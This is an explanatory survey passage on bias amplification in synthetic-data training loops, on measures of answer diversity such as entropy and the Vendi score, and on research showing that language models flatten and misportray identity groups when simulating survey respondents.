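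In the "seeded" version of the experiment, each synthetic biography began with the first 30 tokens of a human-written one, so the model wrote only about half the text. In the "few-shot" version, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. The researchers ran both versions in two ways, each round either continuing to train the latest model or restarting from an earlier one.

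To measure fairness, they gave the model human biographies and had it choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. They compared its accuracy for men and women in each profession and averaged the squared differences into one score, the gap. The gap measures differences in accuracy rather than skew in the generated text, so it does not directly measure bias amplification as defined earlier. For the seeded version, the table shows the gap and the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

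| Round | Gap, continued | MMLU, continued | Gap, restarted | MMLU, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 17.51 | 42.16 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 17.40 | 40.26 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 14.15 | 39.94 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 18.34 | 39.27 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 17.92 | 39.14 |

In the first round, the gap grew in both columns while the MMLU score hardly moved, which supports the claim that gaps widen before ordinary quality measures worsen. The gap was above its starting value in all 20 synthetic rounds, across both versions and both training methods. In the seeded, continued runs, the model also became better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and male professors than female ones, which fits existing stereotypes.

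The pattern is less consistent after the first round. In the restarted runs, the gap fell by more than three points in round 3 and then rose by more than four, so results from single rounds are unreliable. In the continued few-shot runs, the gap peaked at 18.82 in round 2 and returned to 13.45 by round 5. By then, accuracy at choosing professions had fallen from 80 to 72 per cent and the MMLU score was no better than guessing, so the gap may have narrowed because the model became less accurate for everyone.

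Proskurina and colleagues also report that perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the continued, seeded runs. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean that the synthetic biographies had become easier to predict. Perplexity also fell in much of the GPT-2 experiment, even as the articles lost their meaning, so developers should not rely on it to detect either problem.

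### Where the drift leads

Sharpening explains why a skew grows, but not why GPT-2 became more right-leaning after training on balanced articles. In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation based on iterated learning, a theory that cognitive scientists developed to explain how languages change. Each learner in a chain studies examples produced by the previous learner, then produces examples for the next.

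All the learners start with the same prior, which is a probability P₀(h) for every possible explanation h of the examples. After seeing examples d, a learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P₀(h)

In the version that Ren and colleagues analyse, the learner then picks the most probable explanation and uses it to write new examples. They prove that such a chain eventually settles on a peak of the prior, usually the explanation the learners favoured before they saw any data. The original data affect the early generations but gradually lose their influence.

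The result depends on the learner picking the most probable explanation. If each learner instead samples an explanation in proportion to its probability, a chain of ideal Bayesian learners converges on the whole prior, according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). For example, if the prior is 60 per cent for one explanation and 40 per cent for another, sampling eventually produces the first 60 per cent of the time, while picking the more probable one can end up producing it every time. Ren and colleagues argue that language models behave approximately like learners that pick the most probable explanation, though they acknowledge that their assumptions do not hold exactly for every system.

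In one of their tests, a model wrote 20 acronyms in each round, using those from the previous round as examples. When half of the first 20 were common words, about 96 per cent were common words by the end. Passing along only the uncommon ones kept the share of common words at 50 per cent. These loops changed only the prompt, but a similar drift appeared when the researchers trained Llama 2 on its own responses. In each round, another model ranked the responses by helpfulness and the researchers applied DPO. The responses grew steadily longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth with little loss of helpfulness, but too strong an instruction made the responses less helpful.

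If a loop moves toward a model's own leaning, it should also reduce a skew that starts above that level. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, found signs of this when they prompted one small Gemma model with its own outputs over three rounds. A gender-bias score based on the meaning of the text rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting prompts had little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. A second score, based on stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose from 0.200 to 0.342 with the low-bias prompts and barely changed with the high-bias ones. Three rounds are too few to show where either score would settle, and the researchers never retrained the model.

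### How closely the experiments resemble real training

The GPT-2 and Qwen loops replaced the training set with synthetic text in every round. Developers who keep human text in pretraining are closer to the mixed case, in which a skew settles at a limit. In a review of earlier experiments, Wang and colleagues report that a small proportion of human data slowed model collapse but did not fully prevent it, and that keeping all previous data prevented it in several kinds of model. But those results concern quality, and the published GPT-2 study suggests that a skew is harder to stop.

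Filtering helps with whatever the filter checks. Guo and colleagues kept the 70 per cent of passages that another model scored highest for consistency and for how well a reader could recover their content. This kept the link between sentence structure and meaning strong, whereas discarding 30 per cent at random was no better than not filtering. Even with the filter, irregular verbs declined by 15.3 per cent. Such a filter would also keep accepting well-written stories about male engineers, however many it had already accepted. Filtering for stereotypes is not reliable either. When Kattamuri and colleagues removed strongly stereotyped prompts, one measure of bias fell by 43 per cent for the least biased starting set but roughly doubled for the middle one.

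Among current practices, the closed loops are most informative about fine-tuning. Olmo 3's Think line, for example, learned from text that other post-trained models had written. This is one pass from teacher to student rather than ten generations of a model copying itself, and each new model still begins with pretraining on human text. But that single pass can sharpen the distribution far more than the 0.9 temperature does in the engineer example. A skew could therefore grow substantially in one or two generations of fine-tuning, even if human text keeps it nearly stable in pretraining.

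## How the variety of a set of answers is measured

A gender skew can be measured as a single share, but variety is harder to reduce to one number. A set of answers can lose its rare opinions while the common ones stay as far apart as before, or it can keep every opinion while they all move closer together. No measure responds equally to both changes, so a model's answers can seem much less varied than people's by one measure and nearly as varied by another.

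### Questions with fixed options

The group in the four-option question splits 55/20/15/10. A model that had learned this split perfectly would give roughly 81/11/6/3 at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the common measures for both splits, calculated from unrounded shares. Variance and standard deviation can only be calculated from numbers, so options A to D count as 1 to 4 on a scale of agreement.

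| Measure | Formula | Group | Model at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 1 − largest share | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Normalised variance | variance ÷ (length of scale)² | 0.118 | 0.055 |
| Standard deviation | √variance | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Effective categories | exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Collision probability | Σ pᵢ² | 0.375 | 0.666 |
| Inverse collision probability | 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ² | 2.7 | 1.5 |

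The variation ratio is the share of answers that differ from the most common one. It is easy to explain but depends only on that answer's share, so a 55/45 split between two options and a 55/15/15/15 split among four both score 0.45.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean answer. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) divides it by the squared length of the scale, here 3² or 9, to average over questions with different scales. The result is at most 0.25, when a group is split evenly between the two ends of the scale.

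Other researchers divide the model's standard deviation by the human one, which gives 0.68 in this example. Lam and colleagues used this ratio and found that simulated respondents kept only about 24 per cent of the human spread. The ratio of the variances is the square of the ratio of the standard deviations, or 0.46 in the example, so the same loss looks larger in a study that reports variances.

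Variance and standard deviation require options with a natural order. Reordering the options as A, D, C, B would raise the group's variance from 1.06 to 1.50 without changing anyone's answer. Neither measure makes sense for a question such as which party someone votes for.

The number of effective categories is the exponential of the entropy. A value of 3.2 means that the group's answers are as varied as answers spread evenly over 3.2 options. The two splits that share a variation ratio of 0.45 differ on this measure, with 2.0 effective categories for the first and 3.3 for the second.

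The inverse collision probability is also an effective number of options, but squaring the shares gives rare answers very little weight. Suppose 90 per cent of a group hold one view and 10 per cent hold another. If the 10 per cent were instead split evenly among ten different views, the effective categories would rise from 1.38 to 1.74, but the inverse collision probability would rise only from 1.22 to 1.23. Effective categories are therefore the better measure when small minorities matter.

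Collision probability is easier to estimate from a small sample. In the earlier case of ten random respondents, squaring the shares gave too high a figure because the calculation also pairs each person with themselves. Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of different people:

estimated collision probability = Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) ÷ [m(m − 1)]

Here m is the number of respondents and mₐ is the number who chose option a. This estimate is right on average at any sample size. Without the correction, a small human sample looks less varied than the group it comes from, so a model's loss of variety looks smaller than it is.

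The collision ratio in this example is 1.8. Neither collision probability nor effective categories accounts for the distance between options, so a group split between "agree" and "strongly agree" scores the same as one split between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree".

### Measures for open text

Two people hardly ever write exactly the same paragraph, so measures for open text need a rule for how similar two different answers are. The simplest ones count words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and the distinct n-gram score is:

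distinct n-grams = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

The answers "she fixes engines" and "she repairs motors" mean the same thing but score 0.83, because they contain five distinct words out of six in total. Long answers tend to score lower than short ones because common words recur. Wang and colleagues used a variant in their comparison of models with identity groups. They measured the share of an answer's words and word pairs that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of the other 99 answers.

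To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text, much as two numbers represent a place on a map. Developers train embedding models to give texts with similar meanings similar lists. Each list defines a direction, and cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance is then:

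mean pairwise distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of answers

The trace of the covariance matrix is the sum of the variances of the embeddings' dimensions. If all the embeddings have length 1 and the variances are calculated by dividing by n − 1, the trace equals the mean pairwise distance. Wang and colleagues reported both measures, so the agreement between them may be one finding rather than two. Both measures are also averages, so a few distant clusters of answers can score the same as many opinions spread more evenly.

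A contradiction score uses a classifier that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, add 1 for each contradiction and subtract 1 for each sentence that follows from another. Neutral pairs count as 0:

contradiction score = number of contradictions − number of entailments

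Two contradictions, three neutral pairs and one entailment give a score of 1. Because this total depends on the number of answers, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) averages the probability of a contradiction over all pairs. Both versions miss differences between answers that don't contradict each other. If one simulated woman writes about her pay and another about her faith, the pair is neutral and adds little or nothing to the score.

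### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended effective categories to answers that are only partly alike. Their method starts with a table, K, of the similarity between every pair of n answers, with 1s on the diagonal because each answer is identical to itself. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers that are never negative and add up to 1. These eigenvalues, written λ, describe how the answers spread along independent directions, and they replace the shares in the formula for effective categories:

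Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s) ÷ 2 and (1 − s) ÷ 2. The Vendi score is 1 for identical answers (eigenvalues 1 and 0), 1.65 for answers with a similarity of 0.6 (eigenvalues 0.8 and 0.2), and 2 for unrelated answers (eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5). If every pair in a larger set is either identical or unrelated, the nonzero eigenvalues are the shares of the different answers. A hundred answers split 55/20/15/10 would then score 3.2, the same as their effective number of categories.

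The Vendi score can detect variety that mean pairwise distance misses. Suppose stories differ only in the main character's job and the setting. Two stories have a similarity of 1 if they share both, 0.5 if they share one and 0 if they share neither.

| Four stories | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two engineers in a city, two nurses on a farm | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| An engineer and a nurse in a city, an engineer and a nurse on a farm | 0.67 | 2.8 |

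The second set has a higher Vendi score because job and setting vary independently. Mean pairwise distance also becomes less sensitive to new ideas as the number of ideas grows. In a large set of answers, going from ten equally common, unrelated ideas to twenty raises the mean distance only from 0.90 to 0.95 but doubles the Vendi score.

The result depends on how the researcher defines similarity. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality* calculates the Vendi score from overlapping words, so its scores reflect wording more than meaning. If the researcher uses embeddings instead, the choice of model could also matter. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tried five embedding models on one language model's ideas, and its main conclusions held with all of them.

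In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score agreed with the majority of human judges 87 per cent of the time, more often than the other automatic measures. The judges had first confirmed that every set of ideas was coherent and plausible, so this result doesn't show how well the score handles nonsense. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality.

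### Text that only looks varied

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether measures respond to variety in meaning or only in wording. They had people answer a prompt in five different ways, then pick one of their answers and rephrase it five times. In one rephrased set, the prompt is a question about what somebody missed in the first 20 minutes, and all five answers amount to "not much". A good measure should score the rephrased sets lower than the original sets.

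In a second test, a language model wrote the answers at different temperatures. The table gives rank correlations for replies in a conversation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure ordered the sets perfectly. Stasaski and Hearst later used the same tests on their contradiction score.

| Measure | Correlation with temperature | Correlation with variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
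| Distance between sentence embeddings | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Contradiction score | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Distinct n-grams followed temperature most closely and meaning least closely. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the wording of a model's answers, not their meaning. They used much weaker models than today's, so that inference may be out of date, but people wrote the rephrased answers, and a word count would still overstate their variety. The embedding distance, the contradiction score and the human ratings were too close on meaning to rank with confidence.

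Incoherent text also scores well on measures that count words. Wang and colleagues got garbled answers from GPT-4 at a high temperature. These answers were more varied than people's on only one measure, the share of unusual n-grams, which was high because garbled words rarely appear in other answers.

Embeddings only partly solve the problem, because wrong answers can also differ in meaning. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) points out that variety in a model's reasoning can come from different kinds of failure. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) therefore removes invalid answers before measuring variety and reports the share of answers that were valid. Human raters tend to make the opposite mistake. In pilot tests, they gave varied sets low variety scores when the writing was poor, so Tevet and Berant had them rate quality first and then told them to ignore quality when rating variety.

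### Variety and coverage

Coverage is the number of meaningfully different answers in a set, however rare each one is. A model that gives four different answers 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% of the time covers all four, but has only 1.2 effective categories. Coverage is useful to someone looking for possible objections to a product, but a pollster also needs to know how many people share each objection.

Wang and colleagues measured coverage partly with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is the product of the variances along independent directions, whereas the trace is their sum. Personas with random biographies scored highly on this measure, but the researchers note that the answers often contained extra details from the biographies. Such details, like a mention of a cat, can raise the score without adding an opinion.

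*Mind the Gap* (2025) reports precision and recall alongside the Vendi score. These two measures compare a model's texts with a reference set. If the reference set is a group's own answers, recall is the share of those answers that are close to a model answer, and precision is the share of model answers that are close to a human one. A model's recall falls if it omits a view, and its precision falls if it produces views that nobody in the group holds. But a few model answers may be enough to cover a common human view, so recall can fail to detect flattening that makes opinions rarer without removing them.

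*More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) describes broad coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful simulation. A model that gave all four options equally often would have perfect coverage but still overstate support for D by 15 percentage points.

### Variety within groups and between them

Pooling the answers of several groups can hide flattening within each group. Suppose women and men are both evenly split between A and B, but a model has every simulated woman choose A and every simulated man choose B. The pooled answers still have 2 effective categories, as the human answers do, but each simulated group has only 1. A researcher who checked only the pooled answers would miss both the lost variety within each group and the invented difference between them.

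Yao therefore measures the two separately. For the difference between two sets of answers, the formula subtracts the weighted average of their separate Vendi scores from the score of the combined set:

difference = V(both sets) − [w₁V(set 1) + w₂V(set 2)]

The weights w₁ and w₂ are each set's share of the answers. In the example, the difference is 2 − 1, or 1. When Yao randomly split real answers from a single condition in half, the two halves still differed by about 4.0, so only the amount above that level is evidence of a real difference.

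Different questions can have the same effect as different groups. A model that gives one fixed answer to each of 50 questions produces a varied set of 50 answers. *Know Thy Reasoner* avoids this by calculating variety for each question and then averaging the results.

### Spread and accuracy

A model's answers can vary as much as people's and still misrepresent what people think, for example if the model swaps the shares of answers A and B. Accuracy can also be a misleading guide to variety, because the match rate that Li and colleagues analyse is highest for a model that always gives the most common answer.

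Equal variances do not guarantee similar answers either. The table below shows how two groups answer a question on a five-point scale, in percentages.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided group | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Mostly moderate group | 12.5 | 0 | 75 | 0 | 12.5 |

Both groups have a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and about the same number of effective categories (2.0 and 2.1), but they have no answer in common. This difference shows up when the distributions are compared directly. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far each answer would have to move along the scale, is one step. Williams and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and total variation for unordered options.

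In practice, simulated answers differ in shape from human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) measured the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the answers to each of 133 survey questions. Across questions, the skewness of simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of human answers. To see how much of the mismatch came from the simulated answers' narrower spread, the researchers squeezed the human answers to the same mean and spread as the simulated ones. The skewness of the squeezed answers still had a correlation of 0.75 with that of the originals, so the narrower spread explains only part of the mismatch.

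A model can match the distribution of human answers perfectly and still assign those answers to the wrong people. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling a model's predictions among respondents leaves the mean, spread and shape of the answers to each question unchanged. To detect such mismatches, they subtract each question's human average from both the predictions and the real answers, then check whether the remaining differences match person by person. Without the subtraction, a model would get credit just for predicting which questions usually get high answers.

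Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated people. By their criteria, 35 papers compared only averages, 11 compared distributions, and only 6 compared predictions with each person's answers across several questions. Bringing the variety of answers closer to the human level may not improve predictions about individuals. In one test by Ahn and colleagues, fine-tuning raised the median spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human level but made the model worse at predicting how individuals differ on particular questions.

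### Links between questions

A simulation can match the human answers to each question separately and still get the relationships between answers wrong. Suppose half of a group supports only a new tax and the other half supports only a spending cut. If a model chose each answer independently, both questions would still split evenly, but a quarter of the simulated people would support both policies. Argyle and colleagues checked for this kind of error by comparing associations between pairs of survey answers in GPT-3's output and in human data.

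Williams and colleagues tested whether a model that better matches human answers to individual questions also better reproduces how those answers relate to each other. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans and conservatives. They compared the small model Phi-3, given a persona prompt, with OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 each fine-tuned on Reddit posts from one group. OpinionGPT came closer to the distribution of human answers to individual questions for eight of the ten groups.

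For every pair of questions, the researchers then calculated whether groups that gave higher average answers to one also gave higher average answers to the other. The table compares the resulting patterns with the pattern in the human answers.

| | Correlation with human pattern (higher is better) | Typical error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Persona prompts | 0.16 | 0.68 |
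| Human answers shuffled among groups | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Persona prompts did better than OpinionGPT on the first measure, reversing the ranking from the separate questions, but OpinionGPT had the smaller typical error. When the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, persona prompts did better on both measures. Both methods clearly differ from the human pattern, but it is uncertain which comes closer. The correlations use only ten group averages, so they don't show whether the same individual would give both answers.

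### What a fair comparison needs

A variety score means little without a matched human sample. A variation ratio of 0.19 would be correct for a group in which 81 per cent of people choose A. The sample should be drawn from the group named in the prompt and answer the same question as the model, in the same format.

The same method should also score both sets of answers. Wang and colleagues had people place their own written answers on a five-point scale, but used GPT-3.5 to place the models' answers. Any difference in how many of the five points each set covered could therefore partly reflect the difference in grading. Their embedding measures do not have this problem.

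Format can distort the scores too. Group discussions contain remarks such as "I agree with your point". Yao removed these by having a language model extract the separate opinions from each response. Human checkers judged 98.2 per cent of a sample of these extracts to be correct.

Some measures of variety grow with the number of answers, so the sets being compared should be the same size. A Vendi score cannot exceed the number of answers, and a small sample can easily miss the rarest views. Comparing a hundred people with ten simulated ones could therefore make an accurate model's answers look less varied than people's. Yao repeatedly drew random samples the size of the smallest set and averaged the results. Mean pairwise distance does not need this correction, since its expected value is the same at any sample size.

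The length of the texts also affects the measurement. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared early and late parts of long exchanges between models, using samples with equal numbers of tokens. The normalised Vendi score, on a scale from 0.1 to 1, fell from 0.716 to 0.696. This drop is small enough that unequal lengths could have changed the result.

Researchers also need to report the temperature. In the four-option example, a temperature of 0.7 alone would reduce the effective number of categories from 3.2 to 2.6. Yao used 0.7 for most conditions, Williams and colleagues used 0.9, and Wang and colleagues used 1, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. For questions with fixed options, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Skobelev and colleagues did.

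Finally, a study needs several measures with different weaknesses. For open text, a reasonable set would include one measure of wording, one of meaning and a check for nonsense. Choosing the measures before seeing the results prevents a researcher from reporting only the most striking one.

### Which differences count

Some researchers doubt that any general measure of variety can work. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that diversity has meaning only in a particular context, and that the people affected should help decide which differences to measure. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, and Rios-Sialer tracked the nurse's gender and the type of relationship. The nurse was usually a woman in a heterosexual relationship. A general embedding score would have mixed these features with plot, setting and style, so varied plots could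 have hidden the pattern.

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, similarly argue that which differences matter depends on the task. Ten answers to a factual question should agree, while ten solutions to a maths problem can use different methods but should reach the same result. For creative writing, the relevant differences include plot and genre, and for advice, they are differences in point of view.

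In a test of this idea, 22 people judged whether pairs of GPT-4o responses were meaningfully different. Language models that were told which differences mattered for each task had correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with the human majority, compared with about 0.8 for embeddings and 0.65 for vocabulary. The advantage was largest for questions with one right answer, where the correlation for embeddings was only 0.43. For creative writing, the correlation for embeddings was 0.79, higher than for two of the three language models. These differences are uncertain because each task had only 15 pairs, but the overall result supports choosing a measure to suit the task.

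Choosing a measure by context makes studies harder to compare and gives researchers more freedom to pick one that suits their conclusion. The problem is smaller for simulated respondents, because the goal is to match the group's own variety rather than to produce as much variety as possible. A researcher simulating an election can compare each party's share of the vote directly, but one studying what it is like to be blind in America must first decide whether two people who describe the same obstacle in different moods have given one answer or two.

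## How identity groups are portrayed in open-ended text

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as a person with impaired vision and give its thoughts on immigration. One answer mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". That is probably closer to a sighted person's idea of blindness than to what a blind person would say about immigration. This kind of error is called misportrayal, where a model's answers for a group resemble what outsiders say about the group more than what its members say.

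Flattening was easy to see in answers about what it is like to be non-binary in America. The models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as though every non-binary person used the same ones. The human answers varied more. One participant wrote, "I identify as transmasculine and use both he/him and they/them pronouns."

Essentialising means treating an identity as a fixed set of traits. GPT-4 began some replies with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey" when given the persona of a Black woman, and with "Hey buddy" when given that of a white man. Persona prompts make this more likely because the identity label is often the only information the model has about the persona.

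These problems can occur separately. A model that repeated one real blind person's answer a hundred times would flatten the group without misportraying it.

### Why a label can bring up outsiders' writing

Web pages rarely state their author's race, gender or disability. A blind gardener's advice about roses looks like anyone else's, so pretraining gives a model little chance to connect it with blindness. Much of the text that does mention blindness may come from sighted relatives, journalists and novelists. The model learns to associate the word "blind" with this text and draws on it when the word appears in a prompt.

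Wang and colleagues argue that text mentioning an identity group is at least as likely to come from outsiders as from members of that group. If so, misportrayal is a case of bias inheritance and would occur even in a model that fitted its training text perfectly.

The wording of the prompt could matter, though. "I have been blind since birth" is more likely to come from a blind person than a sentence about "the blind" is. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 backstories in the first person, whereas Wang and colleagues told their models to "speak from the perspective of" a group member. The second wording may lead models to draw more on text written by people outside the group, but neither study tested this.

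### Comparing models with members and outsiders

To test for misportrayal, researchers need to know what a group's members and outsiders say. Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For each of 16 identities, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The identities, all in the United States, covered race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability.

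Four models then gave 100 answers per question for each identity. They were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat, and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose developer had removed moralising replies from its training data. The researchers ran the models in July and August 2023, so the results describe an early generation of assistants.

One question asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society. Two more asked about political topics, chosen because earlier survey answers on them differed most between the groups. In separate annotation tasks, people of different races judged whether messages were offensive, and people of different genders rephrased complaints in a positive way.

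The researchers removed phrases such as "as a woman" and compared the answers using six measures of wording, meaning and position on a five-point scale. With four models, this made 24 comparisons for each question. The table shows in how many of these the model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers.

| Persona | Life as a group member (of 24) | Political questions (of 48) |
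|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On the political questions, the models also sounded more like outsiders when answering as members of Generation Z (27 of 48) and as women (26 of 48). The annotation tasks showed no misportrayal, since identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

The counts overstate the evidence because all six measures score the same answers. A score of 23 out of 24 is closer to one consistent finding across four models than to 23 separate findings. For many of the groups, members and outsiders also did not differ significantly from each other, so a model could be measurably closer to the outsiders while being about equally far from both.

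Some participants may also have used a chatbot. One of the researchers read a sample of the answers and judged that 6 of the 100 outsiders imitating non-binary people had probably done so, compared with 2 of the 100 members. For women, the figures were 8 outsiders and no members. The researchers kept these answers because they had no reliable way to filter them out. Two of the six measures compare each model answer with the single most similar human one. Because chatbot answers resemble a model's, even a few of them could have a large effect on those measures, so the results for women and non-binary people may be somewhat exaggerated. The researcher did not check the answers about white people or people with impaired vision for chatbot use.

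The models made the differences between identities larger than the outsiders did, which suggests that they not only imitated outsiders but also exaggerated what they had learned about each group.

Loss of variety was much more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than group members did, on every question and nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only three of the five points on the scale. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored's answers were also less varied than people's, so training a model to be cautious can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the cross-entropy training objective, but that objective does not by itself reward flattening.

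### What names and higher temperature repaired

Names might avoid some of the problems with identity labels, because online text often comes with its author's name. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, using two names each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. With names, the models' answers about daily life and politics were often closer to what Black men and Black women had written, though not in every model. Names made less difference for white men and women.

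This remedy relies on names, so it also can't be used for some of the groups that most need it. A name can't indicate that someone is blind, and it is a poor guide to whether someone is non-binary. Raising the temperature helped even less, because GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

Researchers can sometimes avoid identity labels when they want a wide range of answers but don't need to know what a particular group thinks, as when designers want varied reactions to a product. Wang and colleagues asked models for comments on a friend's move to a new planet, possible harms from an app for renting personalities, and opinions on technology in therapy. They compared demographic personas with personality types, political leanings, star signs and short invented biographies. Demographic labels weren't necessary to get the widest range of answers from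 any of the models. Invented biographies usually produced the most variety, though partly because details from them leaked into the answers. Even star signs worked well in Wizard Vicuna Uncensored.

### Why white personas sound like outsiders too

The white persona had the highest count on the question about daily life, which seems odd if groups are misportrayed because they have written too little text. Wang and colleagues suggest that white Americans write a lot but rarely mention being white, because they tend to see it as the norm. People of other races may be more likely to mention whiteness. The problem is different for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, because other people often discuss them.

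The results fit this explanation fairly well. The count for white people was very high when the question was about being white, but only 15 of 48 when it was about politics. In Stable Diffusion's training captions, writers similarly mentioned gender mainly when it was unexpected. The word "white" may likewise steer the model toward text in which race is already the topic. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody in the study counted who had written the training text that mentions whiteness.

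Misportrayal therefore isn't limited to marginalised groups, though its consequences may be worse for them. A reader can compare an odd description of white Americans with plenty of others, but may have read very little by blind people.

### Uniform stories about subordinate groups

Psychologists have found that people tend to see members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant ones. Even members of a subordinate group may see their own group this way. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (Lee, Montgomery and Lai, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's writing has the same pattern.

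Researchers used the July 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to write 30-word texts about African, Asian, Hispanic and white Americans, with separate prompts for men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, horror stories and social media profiles. The model wrote 500 texts for each prompt, or 52,000 in all. The researchers then used embeddings to measure the similarity between every pair of texts from the same prompt.

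Texts about minority groups were more similar to one another than texts about white Americans were. Average similarity was higher by 0.33 standard deviations for African Americans, 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more similar to one another than texts about men by only 0.037 standard deviations.

If the similarity scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about white Americans about 60 per cent of the time. For women compared with men, the figure would be about 51 per cent, barely above chance. Both results were statistically significant, but significance means little when 500 texts produce 124,750 overlapping pairs.

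The race effect appeared with all seven ways of calculating the embeddings. The gender effect was consistent among African and Hispanic Americans, but among Asian and white Americans its direction depended on the embedding model.

Some of the similarity came from repeated themes. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice" and then praised a man who broke stereotypes. ChatGPT wrote about hardship more often when the subject belonged to a minority. But texts about minorities were still more alike when the researchers compared only stories about hardship, or only stories about other things.

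This study compares groups with one another, not with what their members write, so it can't show how much variety any group has lost. Portrayals of white Americans might also have lost a lot of variety, though less than those of the other groups. Lee and colleagues add that "white American" is an unusual phrase in ordinary writing, so using it in a prompt probably produces text that understates the group's variety. If so, the true gap between white people and minorities is larger than they measured.

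### Later models and other methods

Newer models still write more uniformly about some groups than others, but the size of the difference depends on the model and the method. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, on stories about Black and white men and women. In five of the six, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about white people. Stories about women were also more alike than stories about men in five models, though not the same five.

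The gender gap was larger than the race gap in all three GPT models, the reverse of the 2024 result. The reason is unclear because the later study used different prompts and a different embedding model. In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) showed four models photographs of faces and found that the models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men.

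Lee and Jeon then tested whether stories about Black women were more alike because the models concentrated probability on fewer words at each step. They calculated the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Entropy did not differ significantly between men and women in any of the six models, and the differences by race were small and inconsistent. This could explain why, as they report, the gap between groups in GPT-4 persisted when Lee (2025) varied the temperature in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*.

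The test rules out a generally narrower choice of words for one group, but little else. Two groups can have the same average entropy even if the uncertainty is about a man's profession in one case and the adjectives describing a woman in the other.

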